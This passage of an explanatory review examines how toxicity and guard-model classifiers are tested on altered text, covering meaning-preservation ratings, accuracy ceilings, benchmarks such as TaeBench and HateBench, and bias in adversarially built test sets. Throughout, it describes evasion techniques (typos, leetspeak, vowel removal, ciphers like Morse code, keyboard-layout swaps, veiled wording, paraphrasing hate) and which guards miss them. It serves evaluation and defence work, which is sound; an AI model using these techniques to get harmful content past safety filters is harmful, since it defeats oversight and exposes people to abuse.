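Morris and colleagues collected ten crowd-worker ratings for each of 100 successful alterations per combination of method and dataset. The workers saw the original and altered texts side by side, with the differences highlighted, and rated from 1 to 5 how far they agreed that the changes preserved the meaning. The researchers set the threshold at 4 ("agree"). TextFooler averaged 3.28, and an earlier method by Alzantot and colleagues averaged 2.70.

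The wording of the question matters. Some earlier studies asked whether the two texts were "similar", and Morris and colleagues argue that people say yes when two texts share most of their words, even if the meanings differ.

Jin and colleagues, who developed TextFooler, had reported a more favourable result. They mixed original and altered texts and asked people to label each one separately. The labels for the altered texts matched those for the originals 92 percent of the time for 100 film reviews and 85 percent of the time for 100 sentence pairs from a reasoning task.

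These results are compatible because an edit can change the meaning without changing the label. TextFooler turned "a mildly entertaining 77 minutes" into "a marginally comical 77 minutes", which means something different but is still faint praise. Accuracy depends only on whether the label is right, so the 92 percent is the more relevant figure for an accuracy score, though it comes from a small sample. The meaning ratings matter more when testing whether a classifier treats paraphrases alike.

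Morris and colleagues also tightened TextFooler's rules. They raised the minimum similarity between words from 0.5 to 0.9, required a sentence similarity of at least 0.98 and added a grammar checker. On short film reviews, the average meaning rating rose from 3.37 to 4.18, and the attack success rate against BERT fell from 86.6 to 10.6 percent. Some of that drop comes from rejecting bad edits, but the stricter rules also reject some good ones. In one of the ten examples the paper prints, the original search changed only "passable" to "presentable" in "a passable date film", and the stricter search failed. The success rate for edits that preserve the label is therefore probably between 10.6 and 86.6 percent.

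The results are worse when people judge the replaced words one at a time. In *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, crowd workers rated replacements from four methods on a scale of 1 to 7. TextFooler did best, but fewer than a quarter of its replacements scored above 5 ("somewhat agree"). Many altered texts contain several replacements, and any of them could be bad.

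For AdvGLUE, crowd workers chose labels instead of rating the meaning, and they saw only the texts that had passed the automatic filters. Wang and colleagues report that about 30 to 40 percent of those texts failed because too few of the five workers agreed on a label, and about 20 to 30 percent because the workers chose a different label from the original text's. Misspellings caused less disagreement than word replacements. On unfiltered film reviews, agreement was 0.50 for TextBugger's misspellings and 0.20 for TextFooler's replacements, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

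TaeBench is more relevant to safety classifiers because its seeds are toxic Wikipedia comments and toxic tweets. Zhu and colleagues ran 25 variants of published methods against three stand-in classifiers, collected the texts that the stand-ins labelled harmless, and filtered them in four steps. At each step, annotators judged a random sample of 200 texts. Three people answered each question, and a fourth settled disagreements.

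| Stage | Texts left | Still toxic | Reads naturally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before filtering | 936,742 | 88.5% | 79.6% |
| After removing duplicates | 475,248 | 88.8% | 81.6% |
| After removing bad grammar | 425,048 | 88.7% | 80.9% |
| After removing unnatural text | 401,782 | 88.0% | 85.3% |
| After removing text that models judged non-toxic | 264,672 | 94.2% | 86.0% |

Only 28 percent of the texts remained after filtering, but more than two-thirds of the rest were removed as duplicates, not as invalid texts. The grammar and naturalness filters made no clear difference to the share of toxic texts. This is unsurprising, since a non-toxic sentence, such as one about capable geeks, can still be grammatical and natural.

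The last filter helped, but it probably removed more toxic texts than non-toxic ones. It kept a text only if a prompted language model and a fine-tuned toxicity classifier both judged it toxic. Combining the sample percentages with the totals suggests that it removed about 33,000 texts that were no longer toxic and about 104,000 that still were, although samples of 200 make this split rough. At least one model had failed to recognise each of the removed toxic texts as toxic, so removing them probably made the test easier for other classifiers.

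There is much less evidence on whole-text paraphrases. Becker, Jongen and colleagues (2026), in *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs*, repeated an earlier study in which a language model paraphrased hateful texts to get them past classifiers. They manually reviewed ten of the paraphrases meant to get past Perspective. Five no longer targeted the same group, and four were no longer hateful. (The paper's results table seems to give 40 percent as the share that *stayed* hateful, in which case six were no longer hateful.) They suspect that the paraphrasing model's own safety training softened the texts.

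Ten texts are too few for a reliable estimate. With four failures, a 95 percent confidence interval for the true share runs from about 12 to 74 percent. Such paraphrases are still worth checking, because the suspected cause, training that discourages writing abuse, is common to many language models. If such a model softens every insult it rewords, the test set will contain polite sentences labelled as harmful.

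### Can a model do the checking?

Human checks are slow, so many evaluators use a model to judge whether two texts mean the same thing. They usually validate that model on ordinary sentence pairs that people have rated for similarity. TextFooler's sentence rule uses one such model, whose scores correlate at 0.78 with human ratings, according to Morris and colleagues. That correlation is respectable for ordinary sentences, but it doesn't show whether the score falls when an edit removes an insult. The "capable geeks" sentence came from a family of methods that required a sentence similarity above 0.84.

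Language models used as judges need validation too. In *Guarding the Meaning*, Pinneri and Louizos (2025) used a small language model, Qwen 1.5 4B, to paraphrase chatbot replies and then to judge which paraphrases kept the meaning. They tested the judge on 1,379 sentence pairs that people had rated from 0 to 5. If a rating of 4 or more counts as the same meaning, the judge accepted 301 pairs and was right about 193 of them, a precision of 64 percent. The main text reports a precision of over 90 percent. The appendix shows that the judge reaches this only if it accepts so few pairs that it finds 6.5 percent of the true matches, or if a rating of 3 also counts as the same meaning.

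It doesn't follow that a third of the accepted paraphrases were wrong. Only a quarter of the benchmark's pairs had the same meaning, and a program told to paraphrase should succeed more often than that. The judge accepted 57 percent of the matching pairs and 10 percent of the others. If 80 percent of the candidate paraphrases were faithful, those rates would give a precision of about 96 percent:

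(0.80 × 0.57) / (0.80 × 0.57 + 0.20 × 0.10) ≈ 0.96

This is probably too optimistic, because a slightly wrong paraphrase is harder to spot than two sentences that never had the same meaning. One example in the paper pairs "Don't let anyone in" with "Prevent any unauthorized access", although the second would let in anyone with permission.

Using one model as both writer and judge makes such errors harder to catch. If the model misses the difference between "anyone" and "anyone unauthorized" when it writes, it will probably miss it again when it judges. The benchmark can't reveal this problem because the model didn't write the benchmark's sentences. A different model would be a better judge, but models with similar training may make the same mistakes, so people would still need to check a sample of the accepted paraphrases.

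### The highest score a perfect classifier can get

Suppose every text in a test set has the label "harmful", but a share v of them has become harmless through editing. A perfect classifier labels those texts harmless, and the evaluator marks each of these answers wrong. Its measured accuracy is therefore

1 − v

If 30 percent of the texts are invalid, a perfect classifier scores 70 percent. A classifier would then have to be perfect to reach a pass mark of 70 percent, and even a perfect one would fail if the mark were 75 percent.

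Imperfect classifiers can do better than this. Let m be the miss rate on the texts that are still harmful and f the false alarm rate on those that have become harmless. Then

measured accuracy = (1 − v)(1 − m) + v × f

Because of the last term, false alarms raise a classifier's score. The table shows the formula's results for three invented classifiers on 100 texts, 30 of which have become harmless.

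| Classifier | Flags among the 70 still harmful | Flags among the 30 now harmless | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 70 | 0 | 70% |
| Oversensitive | 63 | 24 | 87% |
| Always "harmful" | 70 | 30 | 100% |

The perfect classifier gets the lowest score. A developer who trusted these scores would choose a classifier that flags compliments.

Adding harmless texts reduces the effect. If half the test set is labeled "harmful" and the other half is labeled correctly, the ceiling is 1 − v/2, or 85 percent in this example. If v is known, an evaluator can also calculate a range for the classifier's accuracy on the valid texts. Suppose all the texts are labeled "harmful", 10 percent of them are invalid and a classifier scores 70 percent. Its accuracy on the valid texts is between 67 percent, if it flags all the invalid ones, and 78 percent, if it flags none.

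Keeping only the texts that fooled a classifier makes v larger. For example, if 100 of 1,000 altered insults have become harmless, a fairly good classifier might miss 180 of the 900 that are still insults and correctly label the other 100 harmless. The search would count all 280 as successes, though 100 of them, or 36 percent, are invalid. Selection would therefore lower the ceiling from 90 to 64 percent. AdvGLUE kept only texts that had fooled three classifiers, which may help explain why its crowd workers rejected so many.

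By the same formula, a perfect classifier would score about 88.5 percent on TaeBench's unfiltered texts and about 94 percent on the filtered ones, if the annotators' judgements are correct. Those ceilings are well above 70 percent, so invalid texts alone wouldn't explain a score of 60 percent on TaeBench. Invalid texts would lower the ceiling a great deal for a set of unchecked paraphrases if the softening Becker and colleagues saw is common.

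### When people disagree about the seed texts

So far, the calculation has assumed that every seed was harmful to begin with. Suppose instead that a share s of the seeds labelled harmful is actually harmless under the policy. Editing is unlikely to make those texts harmful, so the ceiling becomes

(1 − s)(1 − v)

If both shares are 15 percent, a perfect classifier scores 72 percent. The two kinds of error are also hard to tell apart. Annotators judged 11.5 percent of the unfiltered TaeBench texts non-toxic, but some of those texts may have had doubtful labels before any program altered them. The annotators used a broad definition that included propaganda and anything that might cause psychological distress, whereas other people had labelled the seeds for earlier projects.

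For many seeds, there may be no agreed answer. If 60 percent of people would call a teasing remark an insult, a panel of five would label it harmful by majority vote only 68 percent of the time, so a second panel could easily reverse the first one's label. People disagree even about film reviews. To qualify as an AdvGLUE annotator, a worker had to match the existing labels on only 85 percent of a batch of unaltered texts. After the filtering, a randomly chosen annotator still matched the majority on only 87 percent of the altered film reviews.

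Evaluators can separate the effect of editing from doubts about the seeds by giving the same annotators both versions in shuffled order, as Jin and colleagues did. If annotators call 90 percent of the seeds harmful and 80 percent of the altered versions, editing accounts for about ten points of the loss. Evaluators can also drop the texts on which annotators disagree most, as Wang and colleagues did. This gives cleaner labels but removes borderline remarks, which moderators deal with every day.

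## How do current classifiers score on altered text?

Bassani and Sanchez (2025), of the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, tested 15 models on the same altered prompts in *On Guardrail Models’ Robustness to Mutations and Adversarial Attacks*. They altered both harmful and harmless prompts.

Thirteen of the models are guard models: four versions of IBM's Granite Guardian, four of Meta's Llama Guard, two that Nvidia derived from Llama Guard, two sizes of Google's ShieldGemma, and MD-Judge. The other two both use Mistral 7B, a general-purpose model, each with its own moderation prompt. The Llama Guard series accounted for 87 percent of guard model downloads from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, so weaknesses in it probably affect many products.

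The harmful prompts are 100 blatantly unsafe requests from an existing test set, and the controls are 100 harmless prompts. A program picked out the keywords in each prompt and altered only those. There were five types of typo (a deleted, inserted, replaced or swapped letter, or a mix). Each keyword got one typo, and any wrong letters came from neighbouring keys. Six disguises changed the keywords more heavily, for example by removing the vowels, splitting the word or writing it in leetspeak, which replaces letters with similar-looking characters ("charming" becomes "ch4rm1ng"). Three standard ciphers, including Morse code, encoded the letters of the prompt.

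Bassani and Sanchez also used euphemism or metaphor to write a veiled version of each harmful prompt. They did this by hand because automatic methods often changed the meaning. A veiled form of "The lead can't act" might be "The lead should hold on to his day job."

### Fewer misses, more false alarms

The table averages the published error rates for the four Granite Guardians and for the other eleven models.

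| | Granite Guardian: misses | Granite Guardian: false alarms | Others: misses | Others: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 1% | 2% | 9% | 0% |
| Mixed typos | 1% | 21% | 23% | 1% |
| Vowels removed | 1% | 60% | 38% | 2% |
| Leetspeak | 0% | 94% | 18% | 25% |
| Veiled expressions | 6% | not tested | 39% | not tested |

For the eleven other models, one typo per keyword more than doubled the miss rate. Veiled wording, which needs no misspelling, raised the miss rate about as much as removing the vowels did. Larger models didn't always do better. ShieldGemma 9B missed 40 percent of the prompts with mixed typos, while the 2B version missed 33 percent.

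Those figures are based on one version of each prompt. Bassani and Sanchez also counted a prompt as missed if the classifier failed to flag any of its five misspelled versions, which corresponds to worst-case accuracy. By that count, the eleven models missed between 20 percent of prompts (Llama Guard 3 8B, the most downloaded) and 56 percent (ShieldGemma 2B).

In the study, Granite Guardian's results on harmful prompts alone overstate its robustness. None of its four versions missed more than 4 percent of the harmful prompts under any single typo or disguise, but they flagged more harmless prompts as the spelling got worse. Granite Guardian 3 8B caught all 100 harmful prompts in leetspeak and also flagged 92 of the 100 harmless ones.

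Balanced accuracy combines the two halves of the test. It is the average of the share of harmful texts that a classifier flags and the share of harmless texts that it lets through:

(100% + 8%) / 2 = 54%

Granite Guardian 3 8B has perfect recall on leetspeak, meaning that it catches every harmful text. But it is barely better at telling harmful leetspeak prompts from harmless ones than a coin flip, which would score 50 percent.

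A test made only of harmful texts, like the altered abuse texts in TCAB, can't show whether a classifier recognizes the abuse or just flags the alterations. A classifier that recognizes "Y0u 4r3 4 cl0wn" as an insult and one that flags any text with digits inside its words would both score 100 percent. The test also needs harmless altered texts, such as "Wh4t 4 ch4rm1ng f1lm", to distinguish them.

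Of the 15 models, the four Granite Guardians have the highest recall on leetspeak, at 99 or 100 percent, but the lowest balanced accuracy, which also counts errors on harmless prompts. Their balanced accuracy is between 50.5 and 54 percent, while the next lowest model reaches 68. ShieldGemma 9B missed 41 percent of the harmful leetspeak prompts but flagged only 3 percent of the harmless ones, so its balanced accuracy is 78 percent.

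An operator might accept those false alarms, since few people type innocent questions to a chatbot in leetspeak. False alarms on typos matter more because everybody makes typos. Granite Guardian 3 8B handles them better than the leetspeak result suggests. With mixed typos, it missed 1 percent of the harmful prompts and flagged 11 percent of the harmless ones, a balanced accuracy of 94 percent. The smaller 3 2B version flagged half of the harmless prompts with typos, which would make it unusable for people who type badly.

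### Ciphers and the limits of the study

No model did well on ciphers. The highest balanced accuracy in any of the 45 combinations of model and cipher was 64 percent, and in 29 of them the model gave all 200 prompts the same label. Some models labelled everything in Morse code harmless and others labelled it all harmful. The second group would get a perfect score on a test with only harmful prompts.

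Enciphered text doesn't fit the usual definition of an adversarial example, because most people can't read it either. It matters for guard models because the chatbot behind the guard can often decode it. A guard that can't decode it can only block all enciphered text or let it all through.

The veiled prompts have no harmless counterparts, so the study can't show whether Granite Guardian misses few of them because it recognizes the hints or because it flags roundabout phrasing in general. The sample is also small, so zero misses in 100 prompts is compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 3.6 percent. All the prompts are in English, and the harmful ones are obvious. Bassani and Sanchez caution against reading the good results as proof of general robustness. They tested no model above about 9 billion parameters and no commercial moderation service.

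### Newer guard models on disguised Russian

All 15 of those models were available by February 2025. In *HiveTraceGuard-Pro*, Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin (2026) tested a more recent group. They built a small guard model for Russian and English and compared it with 14 others on plain and disguised Russian requests.

The disguised part starts from 345 harmful and 450 harmless requests. A program alters each one in eight ways, including random capitals, inserted symbols, Latin letters and an informal rewrite. One alteration imitates someone typing Russian with the keyboard set to English, so "фильм" ("film") becomes "abkmv". Here are seven of the 15 guards.

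| Guard model | Misses, plain | Misses, disguised | False alarms, disguised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 8% | 15% | 5% |
| HiveTraceGuard-Pro 0.6B | 5% | 13% | 13% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety 4B | 10% | 16% | 11% |
| YuFeng-XGuard 8B | 10% | 21% | 3% |
| Shieldstral 3B | 13% | 24% | 8% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 43% | 38% | 8% |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 38% | 16% | 24% |

Twelve of the 15 guards missed more harmful requests when the requests were disguised, and the miss rate roughly doubled for several guards. The best guards still have low rates of both misses and false alarms. Qwen3Guard 8B caught 85 percent of the disguised harmful requests and wrongly flagged 5 percent of the harmless ones, for a balanced accuracy of 90 percent.

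The three Llama Guards, by contrast, missed fewer disguised requests than plain ones. Disguise raised Llama Guard 4's accuracy on harmful requests from 62 to 84 percent. Its false alarm rate also rose, from 7 to 24 percent, so the model probably flags text for looking strange, as Granite Guardian seems to, and not because random capitals and stray symbols make the Russian easier to understand.

Part of Llama Guard 4's apparent increase may come from the choice of texts. The 7 percent figure covers 4,234 plain harmless requests, but the program altered only 450 of them, and those 450 may be harder. HiveTraceGuard-Pro is the only guard with published results for the same 450 requests before and after the edits. Its false alarm rate was 2 percent on the full set of plain requests, 5 percent on those 450 before the edits, and 14 percent after them.

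The comparison also favours Oblakov and colleagues' own model. They wrote the Russian test set, used it to make decisions during development, and trained on five of the eight kinds of alteration. Three other guards still scored higher than theirs on the disguised requests by F1, which combines recall with precision (the share of flagged texts that are harmful).

### Small drops and what they hide

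F1 is the usual headline number in this field:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

In *Calling the Bluff*, Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested BRACE, their classifier for harmful chat conversations, on altered versions of 500 conversations from a larger, mostly Chinese and English test set. BRACE had an F1 of 0.858 on the unaltered conversations. Writing half of the content words in Latin letters lowered it by 0.001, and replacing words with English translations lowered it by 0.004. Swapping in characters that sound or look alike raised it by 0.011, probably by chance. The only large drop, to 0.776, came from deleting 30 percent of the characters.

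These drops are less reassuring than they look, because a classifier can get a high F1 without reading the text when most of the texts are harmful. About 60 percent of the full dataset is harmful. If the 500 conversations have the same proportion, a program that labels everything harmful has a recall of 100 percent, a precision of 60 percent and an F1 of about 0.75. The fall from 0.858 to 0.776 would then cover roughly three-quarters of the distance to that program's score. The paper describes it as a drop of 9.6 percent. It gives no false alarm rates for the altered conversations, so it isn't clear which kind of error increased.

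F1 is the same to four decimal places whether the program is set to translate 30 or 50 percent of the words, perhaps because it ran out of words it could translate.

Yu and colleagues also report that TextFooler succeeded against BRACE 6 percent of the time, far less often than against BERT in 2019. Some of that difference may well be real progress. But Yu and colleagues don't give the similarity limits they used, and when Morris and colleagues tightened TextFooler's rules, its success rate against BERT fell almost as low. TextFooler's search was also designed for English.

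A separate experiment suggests that BRACE can be stable without understanding the text. Yu and colleagues wrote 60 pairs of conversations that end with the same message but need different labels. For instance, "Everyone should call him a clown" might follow either "This is what the bullies wrote" or "I have an idea for tomorrow". They tested seven versions of their system, including simplified ones. None labelled more than two pairs correctly, and the false alarm rates ranged from 55 to 72 percent. A classifier that mostly reacts to alarming words could pass many tests with altered spelling and still fail this one. The pairs are artificial and nobody outside the team reviewed their labels, so the results don't show how often BRACE would fail in ordinary conversations.

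### When a weak classifier looks robust

*Analyzing Adversarial Strategies and Countermeasures for Cyberbullying Detection* (Juarez, Abdukhamidov and colleagues, 2025) used a search modelled on TextFooler to attack eight kinds of cyberbullying classifier on data from Instagram, Twitter and Vine. Replacing words changed the label in 87 to 88 percent of cases for a GRU, a type of neural network that was common before BERT, and in 10 to 15 percent for CyberBERT, a version of BERT trained to detect bullying. Swapping in look-alike characters worked less often, with a highest success rate of 49 percent in the results table, although the abstract gives 44.

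CyberBERT's advantage may come partly from its input limit. It reads at most 30 tokens (word fragments), and the Instagram conversations average 590 words, so most edits there would fall outside what it reads. The limit can't be the whole explanation, because tweets average 13 words, which should usually fit, and the attack success rate on Twitter was still only 15 percent.

Some of the older classifiers look even more robust. A random forest, which combines the votes of many simple decision rules, changed its label on just 1 percent of the Instagram conversations. But this version had detected only 36 percent of the bullying before the text was altered, compared with 73 percent for CyberBERT. Attack success rates normally leave out texts that a classifier already gets wrong, so a classifier that misses most of the bullying can still have a low rate.

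The 88 percent is also probably too high. Juarez and colleagues took their replacement words from ordinary word vectors, which can place words with opposite meanings close together. In one of the successes they print, "controversial" replaces a crude insult for a politician, and a classifier may be right to stop calling the result bullying.

### Comparisons without any altered text

Many guard model scores available in 2026 don't measure performance on altered text. For example, *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* compares guard models from Meta, Google, NVIDIA and others on 7,232 prompts. Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm, made it in partnership with NVIDIA but says it conducted the analysis independently.

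The prompts come from three public datasets and are unaltered. One of them, XSTest, contains 250 harmless prompts with words that often appear in dangerous ones, similar to "Which film killed at the box office?" Artificial Analysis separately reports how much harmful text each guard catches and how much harmless text it lets through. A test of misspelled prompts needs both figures too, but this comparison doesn't include one.

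When a report calls a new guard model "robust", the word may not refer to altered text. In *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, Na (2026) uses it for LeanGuard, a small guard model whose accuracy holds up when many of the labels in its *training data* are wrong. That property is useful, but it has little to do with whether the model can recognize a misspelled insult.

### A placebo for rewording

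Language models can label the same text differently on two runs, so some of the label changes that evaluators blame on typos may be noise. Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026), in *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards*, measured this noise in 19 guards that decide whether an AI agent's next action is safe, given the user's request and what the agent has done so far. They reworded each request in several ways and, as a placebo, made a version in which only the spaces differed.

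The placebo alone changed 12.7 percent of the labels from gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, and typos changed 12.4 percent. Typos therefore seem to have no effect on this model beyond the noise, but without the placebo, an evaluator would have concluded that they affect it badly. Across typos and five styles of English rewording, no general-purpose model's rate of changed labels rose more than 1.4 percentage points above its placebo rate. Two guards built for agents were less stable, at 1.8 and 3.5 points above theirs.

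This is good evidence that current models cope with clumsy typing in a request. It is weaker evidence about disguised harm, because the rewording changed only the user's request, not the actions being judged. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash never changed a label under any rewording, and it gave identical labels when Demirkiran and Ernstberger removed the request altogether. Its labels were stable because it could judge these actions without the request.

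### What has become easy and what is still hard

Classifiers have improved most clearly on light misspelling. The word-based networks of 2018 lost a misspelled word entirely, but newer models usually recover it. Typos still lower recall, though. *Latent Undertow* (2026) tested probes, which are small classifiers that take a language model's internal activations as input, on seven datasets that the probes hadn't trained on. With the false alarm rate held at 1 percent, typos lowered recall by 1 to 7 percentage points on average. Such averages can understate the effect because they include datasets where the probes caught little even without typos, so recall had almost no room to fall. On datasets where the probes had worked well, recall fell about as much as it did on familiar data.

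The experimenters also made the test easier for the probes by resetting the decision threshold for each kind of altered text to keep false alarms at 1 percent. A live service generally uses one threshold for all text, so the same typos could also cause more false alarms there.

Classifiers still have difficulty with heavily damaged text, but this is partly a problem with the test. After losing 30 percent of its letters, "I enjoyed every minute of this film" might read "I ejod evry mnue o ths flm", and a person can guess the meaning. Other sentences would lose a "not" or the name of the person insulted, so nobody could be sure of the right label.

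Keyboard-layout swaps now cause a higher error rate on harmless text than on harmful text. HiveTraceGuard-Pro missed 12.5 percent of the harmful requests altered this way and wrongly flagged 26 percent of the harmless ones, its highest false alarm rate for any single alteration. During development, changes that reduced one of these error rates on disguised text repeatedly increased the other.

The same model handles rewording worse than misspelling. It missed 31 percent of the harmful requests after an informal rewrite, compared with at most 14 percent for each of the other seven alterations. A lack of training on informal rewrites doesn't seem to explain the gap, because the model hadn't trained on all-capitals or all-lower-case text either, and it handled both much better. Results on the Joint Research Centre's veiled prompts also suggest that rewording is harder, and Pinneri and Louizos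 found guard models that change their labels when a program paraphrases a reply.

Translating a request can affect a classifier's labels more than rewording it. Demirkiran and Ernstberger translated users' requests into five languages, and one guard changed 12 percent of its labels when the request was in Swahili. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters sometimes missed more attacks, while several larger open models blocked more harmless actions. The leading commercial models' results barely changed.

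Results on ciphers are harder to interpret. *Reflex-Guard* caught all 100 harmful prompts in an encoding it hadn't trained on, but reports only recall for encoded text. In the Joint Research Centre's study, five of the 15 models also caught every harmful prompt in at least one cipher, but each of them flagged every harmless prompt in the same cipher.

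## Why does one classifier get different scores on different test sets?

Llama Guard 3 8B scored very differently in three studies. In the Joint Research Centre's study, it caught all five misspelled versions of 80 percent of the harmful prompts. Oblakov and colleagues found that it caught 57 percent of harmful requests in plain Russian. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) found that it caught 22 percent of harmful English prompts.

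Scores differ partly because the prompts differ in language and in how openly harmful they are. They also depend on factors that reading the texts doesn't reveal: how the evaluator chose the seeds, which classifier the alterations target, whether the classifier was trained on similar texts, and whether the texts stay fixed during the test.

### How the evaluator chooses the seeds

An edit fools a classifier by lowering the text's score, so seeds that start just above the decision threshold are the easiest to push below it. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and a misspelling lowers every score by 0.15. If four insults start at 0.95, 0.85, 0.75 and 0.60, only the last one gets through, and the attack success rate is 25 percent. If all four start at 0.60, the same misspelling gets all of them past the same classifier, and the rate is 100 percent.

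*HateBench* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) used 120 hateful texts written by language models. It included only texts that Perspective, OpenAI's moderation service and an open model called TweetHate all flagged. Edits from four published methods and rewrites from a paraphrasing model then evaded these classifiers between 73 and 98 percent of the time.

Becker and colleagues reran the experiment on the same 120 texts, and most of the success rates were within a percentage point of the originals. When they drew 120 new texts from the same collection, the success rates fell by 6.2 points on average, although the ranking of the methods barely changed. A shift that large could raise a classifier's score from 67 percent to 73 percent, past a 70 percent pass mark, without any change to the classifier.

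Their main explanation is a mismatch between two decision thresholds. For OpenAI's classifier, the original team accepted any seed that scored above 0.055 but counted an altered text as a miss if it scored below 0.37. A seed that scored 0.2 was therefore accepted as caught, even though its score already counted as a miss before any edits. Six of the 120 texts (5 percent) scored between the two thresholds.

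The mismatch is a flaw, but it probably explains little of the 6.2 points. It affected only OpenAI's classifier, and the 6.2 matches the published figures for Perspective and TweetHate, which used the same threshold at both stages. (The paper's text names OpenAI's service instead of Perspective, apparently by mistake.) Against a newer version of OpenAI's service, the average drop was about 2 points. The original success rates for OpenAI's classifier also fit a total of about 114 texts, not 120, so the software probably left the six texts out of the count.

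Chance is a likelier explanation, and Becker and colleagues mention it too. With success rates near 85 percent, two random samples of 120 texts can easily differ by 6 points. Their significance test gives a very small p-value, but it treats twelve comparisons as independent when all twelve use the same two samples. The test shows that the old sample was easier to attack than the new one, but not that the selection method caused the difference. The original sample may also not have been fully random. Jailbreak prompts, which are written to get a language model to break its safety rules, had produced 83 percent of the texts in the sample but 95 percent of those in the pool it supposedly came from.

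Becker and colleagues also tried seeds from a different group of language models, some of them newer. The success rates against Perspective and TweetHate changed by 4 to 5 points on average, some up and some down.

### Texts that target one classifier

The choice of target classifier can have a much larger effect. Texts altered to fool one classifier distort comparisons with others, as Jin and colleagues' film reviews did. Selecting unaltered texts can do the same. Suppose classifier A misses 10 of 100 insults, all of them misspelled, and classifier B misses 20, all of them sarcastic. On the full set, A scores 90 percent and B scores 80. If an evaluator builds a test set from only the insults that A misses, A scores zero and B scores 100 percent.

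Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, object that such test sets reward models for being different instead of better. B scores higher because the texts it gets wrong never enter the set. A developer could aim for this by avoiding the data that A was trained on, so that the two models' mistakes don't overlap. Bowman and Dahl also object that the selection removes examples of every skill A has mastered, so the test wouldn't show if a later classifier lost one of those skills.

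Theirs is a position paper, without experiments. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, measured the effect with 18 language models on four reading and reasoning tasks, none of them about safety. They made hard test sets by filtering ordinary ones:

1. Choose one model as the adversary and record its internal representation of every item.
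2. Train many small classifiers on those representations, each on a random part of the training data.
3. For each test item, calculate the share of small classifiers that label it correctly.
4. Remove the items with a high share as too easy, and repeat until few items drop out.

All 18 models were then tested on the remaining examples. In one task, a model has to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, so guessing scores about 33 percent. Most models scored between 80 and 90 percent on the full set. On the set filtered with the strongest adversary, none scored above 45 percent, so the filtered set was hard for all the models, not only for the adversary.

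However, the filtered test set was hardest for models that shared a pretrained base with the filter. Almost all of these models fell several places in the ranking, and none rose. Phang and colleagues had fine-tuned the tested models separately from the ones in the filter, so sharing a base was enough to lower a model's ranking. This matters for guard models because many are related. A test set designed to beat Llama Guard would probably make the two guards that Nvidia derived from it look worse than they are, and make a guard from another family, such as ShieldGemma, look better than it is.

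Writing texts to fool a model seems to cause the same bias. Phang and colleagues tested their models on ANLI, a set of sentence pairs that crowd workers wrote in three rounds, the last two of which targeted RoBERTa-Large. On those two rounds, most models scored no better than guessing, and RoBERTa-Large scored markedly worse than guessing. This evidence is weaker than the filtering results because the study included only two of the models that people had written against.

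The filtering also favoured items with doubtful labels. The stronger the adversary, the less the original five crowd workers had agreed about the items that remained. Some of those items are probably difficult, but others may be ambiguous or mislabelled, as can happen when an edit makes an insult harmless. On two of the tasks, the models' scores were clustered between 35 and 45 percent, so a few disputed items could change the ranking. Phang and colleagues suggest that using several adversaries, as AdvGLUE did, might spread the penalty more fairly, but this would still select too many disputed items.

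There is also direct evidence from safety classifiers. Becker and colleagues trained stand-ins to imitate each of their three classifiers, and the stand-ins gave the same label as the originals on 92 to 95 percent of ordinary texts. They then altered hateful texts to fool the stand-ins. The altered texts fooled the stand-ins at least 94 percent of the time but the originals only 20 to 60 percent of the time. Two classifiers can therefore agree on more than 90 percent of ordinary texts and still get very different scores on a test set built against one of them.

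Such test sets are still useful because they expose weaknesses that ordinary data misses. Ordinary abusive text is full of swear words, so a classifier can score well by recognising those. For *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety* (2019), people tried to write offensive messages that a classifier would let through. Their messages contained less profanity than existing datasets and relied more on figures of speech, negation and knowledge of the world. For example, "You have the charm of a wet sock" insults someone with a figure of speech instead of profanity, and a random sample of rude comments might contain very few insults like it.

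Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues (2020) took this further in *Learning from the Worst*. Over four rounds, 20 trained annotators produced about 41,000 hateful and non-hateful texts. Many were attempts to trick a classifier while watching its verdicts, and the researchers retrained the classifier between rounds. Its accuracy on HateCheck, a separate suite of tests for hate speech classifiers, rose from 60 percent in the first round to 95 percent in the fourth. Such a large gain on a different test suggests that the annotators had found more than the quirks of one model. However, two of the researchers also co-wrote HateCheck, so the projects are not entirely independent and may reflect the same ideas about what is difficult.

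Vidgen and colleagues also found that targeting one model's errors can make a test set less varied. Some annotators reused a sentence template and changed only the group it named, partly because the template exploited a weakness they had already found in the model. The researchers banned these templates after the second round.

A test set built against one classifier is therefore a good way to find that classifier's errors, but a poor way to rank it against others. Phang and colleagues advise testing a wide range of models and not judging a set's difficulty by the score of the model it was built against.

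### Texts the classifier may have seen before

Hard test sets also get easier over time. *Is your benchmark truly adversarial?* (2024) tracked several sets of questions people wrote to trip up language models. TrickMe, the most adversarial set in 2020, became much easier over the next four years, and two others had stopped being adversarial by 2022. Scores might have risen because the models became more capable or because they had trained on the questions.

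Young tested ten guard models on both public and new prompts to try to detect the effect of training. The 1,300 public prompts came from published datasets that developers could have trained their models on, and Young wrote the other 145 for the study. Qwen3Guard 8B, the most accurate of the ten on the public prompts, fell from 91.0 percent accuracy to 33.8 percent on the new ones. Granite Guardian 3.2 5B fell by only 6.5 points, from 56.2 to 49.7 percent. Young suggests that Qwen3Guard may have overfitted to public benchmarks or trained on them, and argues that guards should be judged mainly by how well they generalise.

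Besides being older, the public set contains about 500 harmless prompts, while the new set contains just 10. A guard that rarely flags anything gets nearly all of those 500 right, which raises its score on the public set, but it gets almost no such benefit on the new one. Young's published totals let us calculate accuracy on harmful prompts alone, though only as ranges, because the paper doesn't report results for the 10 new harmless prompts separately.

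| Guard model | All prompts: public | All prompts: new | Harmful only: public | Harmful only: new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
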